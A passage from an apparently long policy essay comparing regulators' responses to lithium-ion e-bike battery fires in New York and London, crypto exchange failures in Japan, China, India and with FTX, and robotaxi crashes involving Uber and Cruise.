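New York State legalised e-bikes in 2020, and food delivery grew quickly during the pandemic. According to the New York Daily News (2025), many delivery workers bought cheap imitation batteries as spares so that they could keep riding all day. The fire department's counts of lithium-ion battery fires rose steeply:

| Period | Fires | Deaths |
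|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 0 |
| 2020 | 44 | 0 |
| 2021 | 104 | 4 |
| 2022 | about 220 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | 1 |
| 2026, to 20 November | 421 | 9 |

In May 2022, five months after a fatal battery fire in one of its Manhattan buildings, the New York City Housing Authority (NYCHA) proposed a ban on keeping or charging e-bikes and their batteries in apartments and common areas. City investigators had suggested such a ban three years earlier, according to THE CITY (2023). NYCHA houses nearly 500,000 people. The ban would have covered 177,000 apartments and made keeping an e-bike at home a breach of the lease, THE CITY (2022) reports. NYCHA wanted every e-bike and battery out of its buildings by 15 October.

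In August, while NYCHA was still collecting comments, a second fatal battery fire, in one of its East Harlem buildings, killed a five-year-old girl and her father's girlfriend. Tenants and delivery workers' advocates still opposed the ban, arguing that it would take away people's livelihoods, and one group showed officials how the bikes and batteries worked. A city council member told Streetsblog NYC (2022) in October that NYCHA would not go ahead, and in November it formally put the proposal on hold.

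The city investigators also changed their advice, and in March 2023 they recommended limiting e-bikes in public housing rather than banning them, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Dept. of Investigation Tells NYCHA* (2023). NYCHA (2024) later told the city council that it had weighed fire safety against the needs of residents who used the vehicles for work or lived far from public transport. NYCHA's *Electric Micromobility Policy* now forbids tenants to keep or charge vehicles they cannot legally ride on the city's streets or in other public areas.

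### Certified batteries, and what happened next

The city chose a product standard for everyone else. Local Law 39, adopted in March 2023, took effect that September. It prohibits businesses from selling, leasing or renting out an e-bike, e-scooter or battery unless an accredited laboratory has certified it to the relevant UL standard, which for scooters is UL 2272. People could keep using the uncertified batteries they already owned.

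Deaths from battery fires in New York City fell from 18 in 2023 to six in 2024 and one in 2025. Injuries, which are less subject to chance because there are more of them, fell from 150 in 2023 to 51 in 2025. Fires kept rising, but more of them started outdoors. The city's fire department counted 90 fires outside buildings in 2023 and 133 in 2024, so indoor fires fell from 178 to 144 (FDNY 2025). The department credited public education, shop inspections and a $1 million advertising campaign, and did not mention the law in its announcement.

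The law probably helped, because it let inspectors act against shops that sold the worst batteries. But it took effect at about the same time as the publicity and the extra inspections, and it did not remove batteries that people had already bought. Advice to charge outside could also have saved many lives without making the batteries any safer. The available figures can't separate these effects.

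In 2026, the city had recorded 421 fires and nine deaths by 20 November (Lebowitz 2026, *City Must Bring Back Successful Lithium-Ion Battery-Swap*). One e-bike fire in October killed four people in a NYCHA apartment in the Bronx. The bike was in the kitchen near the front door, and the fire blocked the way out (Gonella 2026, *Lithium-ion battery caused Bronx fire that killed 11-year-old, FDNY says*). NYCHA's abandoned ban would have forbidden keeping the bike there, although a family that depended on it might have kept it there anyway.

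Another fire killed six people in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, on 5 November. Firefighters found a lithium-ion battery at the scene, but investigators had not established the cause when WNYC's *As battery fires rise* aired later that month. The city's count of nine deaths does not seem to include these six. A single fire can double a year's deaths when totals are this small, so neither the low figure for 2025 nor the high one for 2026 is a reliable measure of the law's effect.

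*Everyone Should Be Furious* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that 61% of the fires in 2026 were outside buildings, up from about a third in 2023, and that 87 were in rubbish trucks. Indoor fires have stayed slightly below the previous year's 167. Much of the increase seems to come from worn-out batteries that people throw away. A delivery worker may recharge several times a day, which ages a battery quickly. A senior fire official told the council that even a certified battery can become dangerous once the weather and the streets have damaged it. Local Law 39 regulates the condition of batteries when they are sold, so a disposal rule would do more to prevent fires in old batteries that people throw away.

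Officials also disagree about how well the sales rule works. The fire department says it now rarely sees uncertified batteries in shops, though people can still get them online or on the black market. *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the city's consumer agency inspected more than 200 shops in August and September 2026 and issued over 130 violations, some for selling uncertified vehicles and others only for failing to display safety information. Before it expired, a $2 million trade-in scheme replaced unsafe batteries or bikes for about 400 of the city's estimated 65,000 delivery workers.

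In November the council considered making it illegal to own or use an uncertified battery. Critics objected that this would punish delivery workers who may not know that their batteries are faulty. On 3 December it voted instead to ban e-bikes and scooters that can reach 25 mph under power, which would still let delivery workers use slower ones. The main reason was crashes, including one on the Queensboro Bridge that killed two people. If Mayor Zohran Mamdani signs the bills, sales will end after one year and use after three (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *NYC Council votes to prohibit electric bikes capable of speeds 25 mph*, 2026). Delivery workers' groups supported ending sales but wanted five years and $100 million for trade-ins before anyone faced a penalty (Gonella, *NYC Council poised to pass sweeping e-bike safety measures*, 2026).

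### London keeps them off the trains

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground and most of the city's other public transport, acted after far fewer fires. In 2021 an electric unicycle that staff had taken in as lost property burst into flames in the control room at Stanmore station. On 1 November an e-scooter caught fire on a packed train at Parsons Green, and one passenger suffered smoke inhalation. The fire brigade advised a ban, according to TfL's reply to a freedom of information request.

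TfL (2021) announced on 9 December that it would ban all privately owned e-scooters and e-unicycles, including folded ones, from its premises and services four days later. Its review blamed defective batteries for the fires. Private e-scooters did not have to meet any minimum vehicle standard in Britain (Spencer, 2021, *E-scooter fires spark TfL ban*), so TfL could not simply ask owners for a certificate. Riding private e-scooters on public roads was also illegal, so the ban affected few lawful journeys.

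E-bikes were legal on the roads, and Transport for London (TfL) had no e-bike ban until 2025. One caught fire at Sutton railway station in March 2024, and another filled the platform at Rayners Lane with smoke on 27 February 2025. The train drivers' union, Aslef, threatened to strike unless TfL banned them, road.cc reports. From 31 March, TfL barred non-folding e-bikes from the Underground and its main rail services, with fines of up to £1,000.

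Many of the dangerous e-bikes were ordinary bicycles converted with kits. A ban on conversions alone would have been more precise, but TfL said its staff would have trouble telling modified bikes from unmodified ones (Greenwich Wire, 2025). TfL exempted folding e-bikes, which staff can recognise by sight, because there are fewer opportunities to convert them and it knew of no fires involving them in London.

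### Why a train operator can ban what a city certifies

A battery fire is much more dangerous in a tunnel than in the street, because it grows fast, fills the space with toxic smoke and leaves passengers nowhere to go. So TfL had reason to worry about even a very small chance of fire. Certification lowers that chance, but a guard at a busy station can't check how a battery was made or whether its owner has since dropped it. Airlines had the same problem with hoverboards in 2015.

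The burden on careful users matters just as much. TfL's rule is sweeping within its own network, but someone with a safe e-bike can still own it and ride it across London. A city-wide ban in New York would have taken away the vehicles that tens of thousands of people use for work. A legislature can also require manufacturers and shops to sell safer products, whereas a train operator can only decide what to allow on its network. TfL's bans don't protect people from fires at home. The London Fire Brigade attended 206 e-bike and e-scooter fires in 2025, two people died, and the brigade was still calling for urgent action (London Fire Brigade, 2026).

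NYCHA and TfL were both responsible for enclosed spaces where a fire could trap people, but NYCHA was in a harder position. A passenger can leave an e-bike outside the station, while a tenant who isn't allowed to keep one at home often has nowhere else to put it. A ban on storing e-bikes would have made it nearly impossible for a delivery worker in public housing to own one.

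## Crypto exchanges: licences in Japan, closure in China

Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin are digital tokens that people can send each other online without a bank, and exchanges are companies where people buy and sell them for ordinary money. An exchange can lose its customers' money and carry on trading for months, whereas a battery fire is obvious at once. Japan began licensing exchanges after one of the first big failures. China closed its exchanges, and India's central bank tried to cut that country's exchanges off from the banking system.

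Owning a coin in practice means controlling its private key, a secret number that authorises transfers. People can keep their own keys on a phone, a memory stick or paper, but many leave them with an exchange, which shows each customer a balance and usually pools everyone's coins. A hacker or dishonest manager who gets the keys can send those coins away within minutes, and no bank can reverse the transfer. If the exchange goes bankrupt, customers may have to wait for repayment alongside its other creditors. An exchange can make theft harder by keeping keys in a "cold wallet", which has no internet connection, but it usually keeps some coins in an online "hot wallet" so that it can pay withdrawals quickly.

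### Mt. Gox and Japan's first exchange law

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, once said it handled around 80% of the world's bitcoin trading. In February 2014 it stopped withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy protection, admitting that 850,000 bitcoins, worth around $480 million at the time, had disappeared. It later found about 200,000 of them in an old wallet. The finance minister, Taro Aso, told reporters on 4 March that the government did not yet know whether this was a crime or just a bankruptcy. He also asked whether bitcoin was a currency and who had jurisdiction, according to *Press Conference by Taro Aso* (2014) from the Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial regulator.

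Japan passed its exchange law before a court had decided who was to blame. Prosecutors charged the exchange's head, Mark Karpelès, with embezzlement in 2015. In 2019, when the law was two years old, a court acquitted him of that charge but convicted him of falsifying records. Lawmakers could write the law without knowing who had taken the coins because the bankruptcy had already shown that the company owed its customers far more than it held.

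The law followed advice given in December 2015 by the Financial System Council, a government advisory body, and published in English as *Strategies for Reforming Japanese Payment Systems* (2016). The council wanted exchanges to keep customers' assets apart from their own. Other financial firms could do this by placing assets in trust, but Japanese law had not settled what kind of property a coin was, so exchanges could not do the same with coins. The council instead recommended checks by outside accountants, citing the loss of customers' assets at the failed exchange. Small exchanges asked for low capital requirements, and the council agreed to balance customers' safety against innovation.

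Besides the failure of Mt. Gox, Japan faced international pressure to regulate exchanges. In June 2015 the leaders of the G7 group of rich countries promised to regulate virtual currencies. The same month the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, told countries to register or license exchanges and make them identify their customers. Japan would probably have registered exchanges even if Mt. Gox had not failed. The failure better explains why the law also protected customers' assets. Parliament passed the law in May 2016, and it took effect in April 2017.

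| In force | Requirement | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Separate customers' assets, outside audits, minimum capital | Mt. Gox was insolvent and customers' assets were missing |
| April 2017 | Registration, with inspections and orders to improve or stop | FATF guidance, and doubt over who was responsible for Mt. Gox |
| April 2017 | Identity checks and reports of suspicious transactions | International pressure over money laundering |
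| May 2020 | At least 95% of customers' coins offline, and the exchange's own coins to match the rest | Thefts from hot wallets |
| May 2020 | Customers' cash in trust | Misuse of money that customers had deposited |
| By mid-2026 | Officials may order an exchange to keep assets in Japan | The risk that a failing exchange would send assets abroad |

### The thefts that came after registration

Exchanges that were already in business could keep operating while the FSA considered their applications. Coincheck was one of them when hackers broke in on 26 January 2018 and took about 523 million units of a coin called NEM, worth some $530 million, all from a hot wallet. The law required exchanges to keep their systems secure but did not limit how much they could hold online. Coincheck repaid about 260,000 customers from its own funds.

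Thieves took another 6.7 billion yen from the exchange Tech Bureau that September. Aso said the company had already received two business improvement orders (Financial Services Agency, 2018). Officials knew of problems at Tech Bureau and had the power to act, but their orders did not get its systems fixed in time.

Parliament amended the law in May 2019, and the new rules took effect on 1 May 2020 (Morrison & Foerster's *Japanese Cryptocurrency Update*). An exchange may now keep no more than 5% of its customers' coins online, in a "hot wallet", and must own at least as many coins itself as it keeps there for customers (Greenberg Traurig's *Growing Concern on Safekeeping of Crypto Assets*). An exchange that holds 100 billion yen in customers' coins can put at most 5 billion yen's worth in its hot wallet, and needs another 5 billion yen's worth of its own to match. If thieves empty the hot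 wallet, the exchange can replace everything they took. The limit is a good example of a precise rule because it deals directly with how Coincheck lost the coins and lets exchanges stay in business.

Japan's wallet rules work only if thieves can reach nothing beyond the hot wallet, which is connected to the internet. On 31 May 2024, hackers stole 4,502.9 bitcoins, worth $308 million, from the registered exchange DMM Bitcoin. American and Japanese police later blamed North Korean hackers, who had tricked an employee of the company that supplied DMM's wallet software and then probably altered a genuine transfer request. Keeping a key offline makes it harder to steal, but doesn't prevent staff from using it to approve a transfer that somebody has tampered with.

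The FSA also found more ordinary failings. According to The Record's *Japanese crypto service shuts down after theft of bitcoin worth $308 million*, DMM Bitcoin had nobody in charge of managing system risk, a small group handled risk, security and development together, and departments audited themselves. The company had also broken rules on transfers and failed to keep logs that would have helped investigators. The regulator issued another improvement order, dated 26 September in its *FSA Weekly Review No.605* (2024). DMM Bitcoin borrowed 55 billion yen to replace the coins, then decided to close and transfer its customers to another exchange.

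Large thefts and poor internal controls recurred in Japan despite registration, but the licensing regime did better at protecting customers from the losses. Mt. Gox's customers waited until July 2024 for their first repayments in bitcoin, while Coincheck paid within two months and DMM's customers kept their balances. This was partly luck, because Coincheck was very profitable and DMM belonged to a large group that could raise money.

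In the Financial System Council's *Report by the Working Group on Crypto-asset Systems* (2025), a later group of experts accepted that the rules needed to go further, writing that relying on cold wallets alone "no longer guarantees safety". They wanted exchanges to set aside reserves for compensating customers and wanted new duties for companies that supply critical software, according to a summary in the Financial Services Agency's *Report of the Financial System Council's Working Group on Crypto-asset Systems* (2026). By October 2025 Japanese exchanges had more than 13 million accounts, and over 80% of individual accounts held less than 100,000 yen.

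More recently, the FSA was receiving over 350 inquiries and complaints about crypto a month, mostly about fraudulent investment offers or transactions rather than hacking. On 15 July 2026 parliament moved crypto from the payments law to the law governing stocks and other investments (AsiaOne's *Japan to recognise cryptocurrency as 'financial assets', NHK says* (2026)). The new law prohibits insider trading, requires issuers to publish information every year and raises the maximum prison term for running an unregistered crypto business from three years to ten. It should take effect within a year of promulgation, according to 蕃新聞's *日本國會通過法案，將加密貨幣歸類為金融商品* (2026).

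### China closes its exchanges

Chinese regulators barred banks from handling cryptocurrencies in 2013 but let exchanges operate for another four years. On 4 September 2017, five months after Japan's law took effect, the central bank and six other agencies banned initial coin offerings, in which a business raises money by selling newly created coins. They ordered organisers to refund investors and told trading platforms to stop exchanging coins for money. Local regulators then pressed the exchanges to shut. BTCC, one of the largest, stopped trading in China at the end of September, and Huobi and OKCoin followed by the end of October.

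China closed its exchanges in response to a run of speculative coin offerings, not a theft from an exchange. A government-backed research body counted 65 offerings in the first half of 2017, which raised 2.6 billion yuan from about 105,000 people. Officials called this illegal public fundraising and suspected some organisers of fraud. A ban on the offerings alone would have addressed the complaint more precisely. Closing the exchanges as well stopped people from trading coins unrelated to the offerings, including bitcoin.

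China went further in September 2021. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, signed by ten national bodies including the supreme court, declared virtually every crypto business an "illegal financial activity". The notice covered exchanging coins for money or other coins, providing price information and selling derivatives. Foreign exchanges could not serve Chinese residents online, and their staff in China could be held responsible if they did. Internet companies could not carry crypto advertisements, and no business could register a name containing the word "cryptocurrency". On the same day, the country's economic planners announced tougher action against mining, the computing work that creates new coins (gov.cn).

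Owning coins did not become a crime, but the notice warned that contracts for investing in them could be void if they offended "public order and good morals", leaving investors to bear their own losses. The notice was a sweeping ban on the trade, with no end date and no licence that a careful exchange could apply for. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* records that a 2026 notice, which also deals with tokens representing other assets, repealed the 2021 one.

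In a 2021 notice tightening controls on crypto, China's central bank cited gambling, fraud, pyramid schemes, illegal fundraising, money laundering, and disruption to the economy and financial markets. It repeated its concerns about fraud, money laundering and financial stability in questions and answers published with the notice, as Davis Polk's *China further tightens controls over crypto transactions* explains. Outside analysts often add capital flight as a reason. Chinese citizens can normally buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year, but they can get around the limit by buying coins with yuan and selling them abroad for dollars. The notice does not mention capital flight, although the foreign exchange regulator was among the agencies that signed it.

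In 2018, after the closures, China's central bank said that the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading had fallen from over 90% to under 1%. This is good evidence that the open, domestic market had gone, but it does not show how much people in China still traded, because the yuan figures leave out anyone who buys coins from a private seller and then trades them on a foreign exchange. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that over $50 billion in crypto moved from Chinese addresses to other regions in the year to mid-2020. It called this an upper limit on capital flight, since people send coins abroad for many other reasons.

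The central bank's justification for the 2021 notice is harder to reconcile with a successful ban, because the bank said that trading and speculation had been "on the rise recently", four years after the exchanges closed. AP's *China Declares Cryptocurrency Transactions 'Illegal'* (2021) reports that officials were also worried that mining and trading might still be going on.

Trading continued after the second round too. Chainalysis estimated that people in mainland China received $86 billion in crypto between July 2022 and June 2023, compared with $64 billion in Hong Kong, where trading was legal. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Chinese users of Binance, the world's largest exchange, had traded $90 billion in crypto-related assets in a single month. Chainalysis has to infer users' locations, partly from web traffic, which is harder when people use software to hide them. The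 estimates are rough, but they are too large for the ban to have ended trading. The ban may still have kept out millions of people who would have opened an account with an ordinary Chinese company, though their number can't be measured.

### India's central bank cuts off the money

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), acted less directly. On 6 April 2018 it told every bank and payment company it regulated to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies, and gave them three months to end existing relationships. Like the Indian aviation regulator's 2014 drone notice, the order referred to general risks and did not name an incident. The RBI had warned the public about crypto three times since 2013.

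Trading stayed legal, but exchanges could no longer use banks to receive or pay out customers' rupees. Three exchanges had about 1.7 million verified users between them and handled around 50 billion rupees of transactions a month. The industry's trade association, several exchanges and some of their founders and customers took the RBI to court, and on 4 March 2020 the Supreme Court set the order aside.

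Justice Ramasubramanian (2020) accepted much of the RBI's case in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India*, agreeing that a central bank deserves deference on economic policy and can act before harm occurs. But India's constitution gives citizens a right to carry on a trade, subject to reasonable restrictions, so the court considered who had lost that right. Hobbyists had no trade to protect, and professional traders could still swap one coin for another or spend coins at the few businesses that took them. Exchanges had no alternative to bank accounts, the "lifeline" of their business, and the order had almost wiped them out, so the RBI had to show that the public interest justified it.

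The court used a four-part test of proportionality:

1. Does the measure have a proper purpose?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and that purpose?
3. Is there no less invasive alternative?
4. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?

The judges found that the RBI had considered no alternatives before it issued the order. In August 2019 they told it to respond to the industry's suggestions, and it rejected each one. It argued that minimum capital requirements for exchanges would not stop anonymous transfers, that compulsory insurance was a matter for another regulator, and that an industry-run body could not be trusted with anything resembling control of a currency. The judges accepted that the RBI had now at least considered the suggestions, and chose not to examine whether its answers were convincing.

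The lack of evidence that banks had been harmed mattered more. The RBI had issued the order to protect the institutions it regulated, yet in more than five years it had not found that exchanges had damaged any of them. It cited GainBitcoin, a 20-billion-rupee fraud, but that had hurt investors, not banks. Ramasubramanian wrote that there should have been "at least some empirical data about the degree of harm" to the banks. The government's change of position also weakened the RBI's case. One government committee had first called a ban a possibly extreme tool and drafted a bill that would have allowed trading on recognised exchanges, but in February 2019 it recommended a total ban. The court held that the order was disproportionate because crypto was still legal and there was no sign of damage to the banks.

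One could reasonably object that requiring a central bank to prove damage seems to take away its power to act before harm occurs, because if it acts early enough there will be no damage to show. The objection would be stronger if the RBI had acted in 2013. By 2018 banks had been serving exchanges for years, so the RBI could have looked for losses, frozen accounts or fines that resulted. The judgment also left room for Parliament to pass a law against crypto itself, which it could have justified by harm to investors. The RBI could not use that harm in the same way because its order was meant to protect banks.

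India's Supreme Court could remove the Reserve Bank of India's order, but it had no precise rule to put in its place. Parliament taxed crypto gains at 30% from April 2022, and in March 2023 the government brought exchanges under the money-laundering law. Unlike Japan's rules, neither measure covered how exchanges should look after their customers' keys. Thieves took at least $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in 2024, according to The Record.

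### FTX and the laws that were already coming

FTX, run from the Bahamas by Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the world's largest exchanges when it collapsed in November 2022. It had secretly let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with about $8 billion missing. An American jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

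Japan had regulated against this failure after Mt. Gox, and FTX had a licensed subsidiary there. As the group was failing, Japanese officials ordered the subsidiary to suspend business and keep its assets in the country (Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions against FTX Japan, Inc* (2022)). Its customers could withdraw their money and coins from February 2023, while most other FTX customers waited until 2025 for their first payments. The requirement to keep customers' assets separate seems to have worked, which is the best evidence in its favour. Lawyers for the bankrupt company estimated that about 8% of its customers were in mainland China, where no exchange could legally serve them.

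The order to keep assets in Japan relied on investment law, which applied because FTX Japan also had a licence to deal in financial instruments. The payments law, which covered ordinary exchanges, gave officials no such power. Parliament added that power to the payments law in June 2025. Of the laws discussed here, this amendment has the clearest connection to FTX.

Negotiators agreed on the main terms of the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, known as MiCA, on 30 June 2022, more than four months before FTX failed. The law is nevertheless often described as a response to FTX. The European Commission had proposed it in September 2020, partly because of Facebook's plan for its own currency. FTX's failure gave supporters a good argument for finishing the law, which was formally adopted in 2023. Its rules for exchanges have applied since 30 December 2024. Exchanges need a licence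 from one member state, which lets them operate throughout the EU. They must keep customers' assets separate, and they are liable for coins lost through hacks or faults attributable to them. Countries could let existing companies carry on without the new licence until 1 July 2026 at the latest.

In the United States the scandal first delayed legislation. A Senate bill introduced in August 2022 would have put exchanges that traded bitcoin and similar coins under the federal commodities regulator. Bankman-Fried had lobbied for it, and after his company failed few politicians wanted to be associated with the bill. New York had required its own licence since 2015, but there was still no federal licence designed for crypto exchanges. Regulators sued several companies under older laws, including Binance and Coinbase in 2023, then dropped both cases in 2025 under a new administration.

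Congress passed its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, and requires issuers to back each one with cash or safe assets such as short-term government debt. It takes effect by January 2027. Work on stablecoin rules had started before FTX failed, and the law does not regulate how exchanges keep other coins. The CLARITY Act would, by requiring exchanges to register with a federal regulator and keep customers' assets separate from their own, which Japan has required since 2017. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025, and a year later politicians were still fighting over it, partly because of President Trump's own crypto holdings.

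## Driverless cars: one company suspended in California

In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its main competitor, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept carrying passengers in the city. Driverless cars film their own crashes, so the company running them usually knows within hours what happened, but regulators often depend on that company to tell them.

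### Arizona stops Uber's tests

Arizona had made a similar choice five years earlier. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors detected her about six seconds before impact, Fortune (2018) reports, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined that the car needed to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking and relied on the employee in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone.

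Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. He had welcomed the company to Arizona in 2016, when it left California after a dispute over permits. The suspension applied only to Uber, and Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix that December. Ducey could not yet have known whether the fault lay with Uber or with self-driving cars in general. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also asked for a federal review of test vehicles before they went on public roads, according to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019).

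### Twenty feet in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman crossing Market Street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again with her underneath, reaching 7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police later judged that driver most at fault.

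The second movement came from a safety feature in Cruise's software that could make a car pull over after a collision so that it didn't block traffic. This is sensible after a minor collision with another vehicle, but the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect the person under the car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* names the "collision detection subsystem" as the defective component. Cruise said the corrected software would have kept the car still.

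### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials. The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) published its report. By the morning after the crash, over 100 employees had been told about the dragging, but senior managers were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. They showed reporters a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

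Cruise briefed several agencies on 3 October. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging unless somebody asked. This went wrong in a different way at each agency:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had a poor connection, and the presenter paused the video at the impact and never restarted it. Cruise sent a full copy a few hours later.
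- California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, left its meeting unaware of the second movement. Cruise said it had played the whole video, possibly with interruptions.
- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, got a phone call that did not mention the dragging. It received a full video on 19 October.

San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the video that afternoon without technical trouble. They noticed the movement at once and had Cruise replay the video up to six times. Cruise therefore did not keep the dragging from every agency, but it relied on the video to convey this most important fact, and a poor internet connection could prevent officials from seeing it.

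The written reports are harder to excuse. Federal rules required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had a paralegal draft the first report. He said he did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who checked his draft did not add it. In the ten-day update, Cruise left out the dragging again and said there was nothing new. It first reported the dragging to NHTSA under those rules on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it.

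Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and GM, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm interviewed none of the regulators. Ten months later, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. There was no trial, so no court tested the evidence of intent.

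### The suspension and the fines

On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for commercial service and one for testing. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for stopping the commercial service: the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The order states that the video the DMV saw ended at the first stop, and that officials learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but a forensic review could not determine whether it had played.

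The suspension had no end date, but the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said the department would consider reinstating Cruise once the company met its requirements. These included explaining the cause of the crash, showing that it had tested its fix, and accounting for the missing information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, it chose to stop driverless operations everywhere else too.

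Before the suspension, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet. It made the request in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed. The DMV could increase the pressure on one operator in steps because every driverless car on the road depended on a permit.

Other authorities took longer to act:

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 |
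| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, and two years of extra reports on mileage, software changes and traffic violations |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000, and three years of supervision under a deferred prosecution agreement |

The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information, the legal maximum at $7,500 a day for 15 days. Cruise had first offered $75,000. San Francisco's transport agency wanted an independent investigation, but the commission relied on the law firm's report, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024), which also says that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million. NHTSA's *Consent Order* penalized Cruise for the incomplete crash reports. The prosecutors' agreement covered similar conduct and allowed them to revive the criminal charge if Cruise broke its promises within three years, according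 to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The three fines came to about $2.1 million, which is tiny beside the cost of running the business. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and did not mention the crash. But Cruise had been unable to carry paying passengers without a driver in California for more than a year while Waymo grew there, so the suspension, though intended to be temporary, probably made the business harder to justify.

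### Why Waymo kept its permits

California authorises driverless cars company by company. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise expand its paid service in San Francisco under *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) and separately approved Waymo's expansion. Officials could therefore stop Cruise without writing a new law or changing any other company's permit.

The reasons for the suspension also applied only to Cruise. Investigators could trace the dragging to a specific piece of Cruise's software, and the misleading account came from Cruise's staff. Neither legal ground allowed the DMV to suspend a company just because its competitor had failed. The department made no finding about how Waymo's cars would behave with a person underneath, though it might have been prudent to ask, since any driverless car needs some rule for what to do after a collision.

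Some officials wanted wider restrictions. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, welcomed the suspension in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) and repeated the city's call for the CPUC to reverse the "unlimited expansion" of all driverless services. The city had complained for months about robotaxis, including Waymo's, blocking traffic and fire engines. It had little power to restrict them because the state controlled the permits, whereas Paris could end scooter rentals by letting its own contracts expire.

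### The federal duty to report crashes

In June 2021, NHTSA began requiring companies to report incidents involving automated driving. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and at first they had to report serious crashes within a day. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person stays alert. It does not require companies to seek approval before putting a car on the road.

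The reporting duty helped officials to investigate Cruise. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It based the inquiry on two crash reports it had received under the order and two incidents it had found on social media.

Companies complained about paperwork, and NHTSA loosened the duty in 2025. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June of that year, a company has five days to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the last 30 seconds before impact and the crash led to any of the following:

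- a death, or somebody going to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag going off
- a tow truck removing a vehicle, if the car had an automated driving system

Companies include less serious crashes involving an automated driving system in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. They include crashes with less damage only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The reporting deadline runs from when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. A late, incomplete or false report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

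Giving companies five days to report instead of one means that NHTSA may learn of a dangerous fault later. However, Cruise's case suggests that the deadline matters less than who writes the report. Cruise filed its one-day report on time but left out the dragging, and its ten-day update left it out too. The 2025 revision also dropped the compulsory ten-day update, so a company must now send one only if it has materially new or different information, by the middle of the following month.

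The order makes it easy to link a crash to a company, but as with scooter injuries, crash totals are a poor way to compare safety without figures for distance travelled. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects. It decided to keep the 2025 version, rejected a proposal to add near misses because of the extra work for companies, and said it was planning a permanent rule.

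### Tickets, recalls and attempts to keep drivers on board

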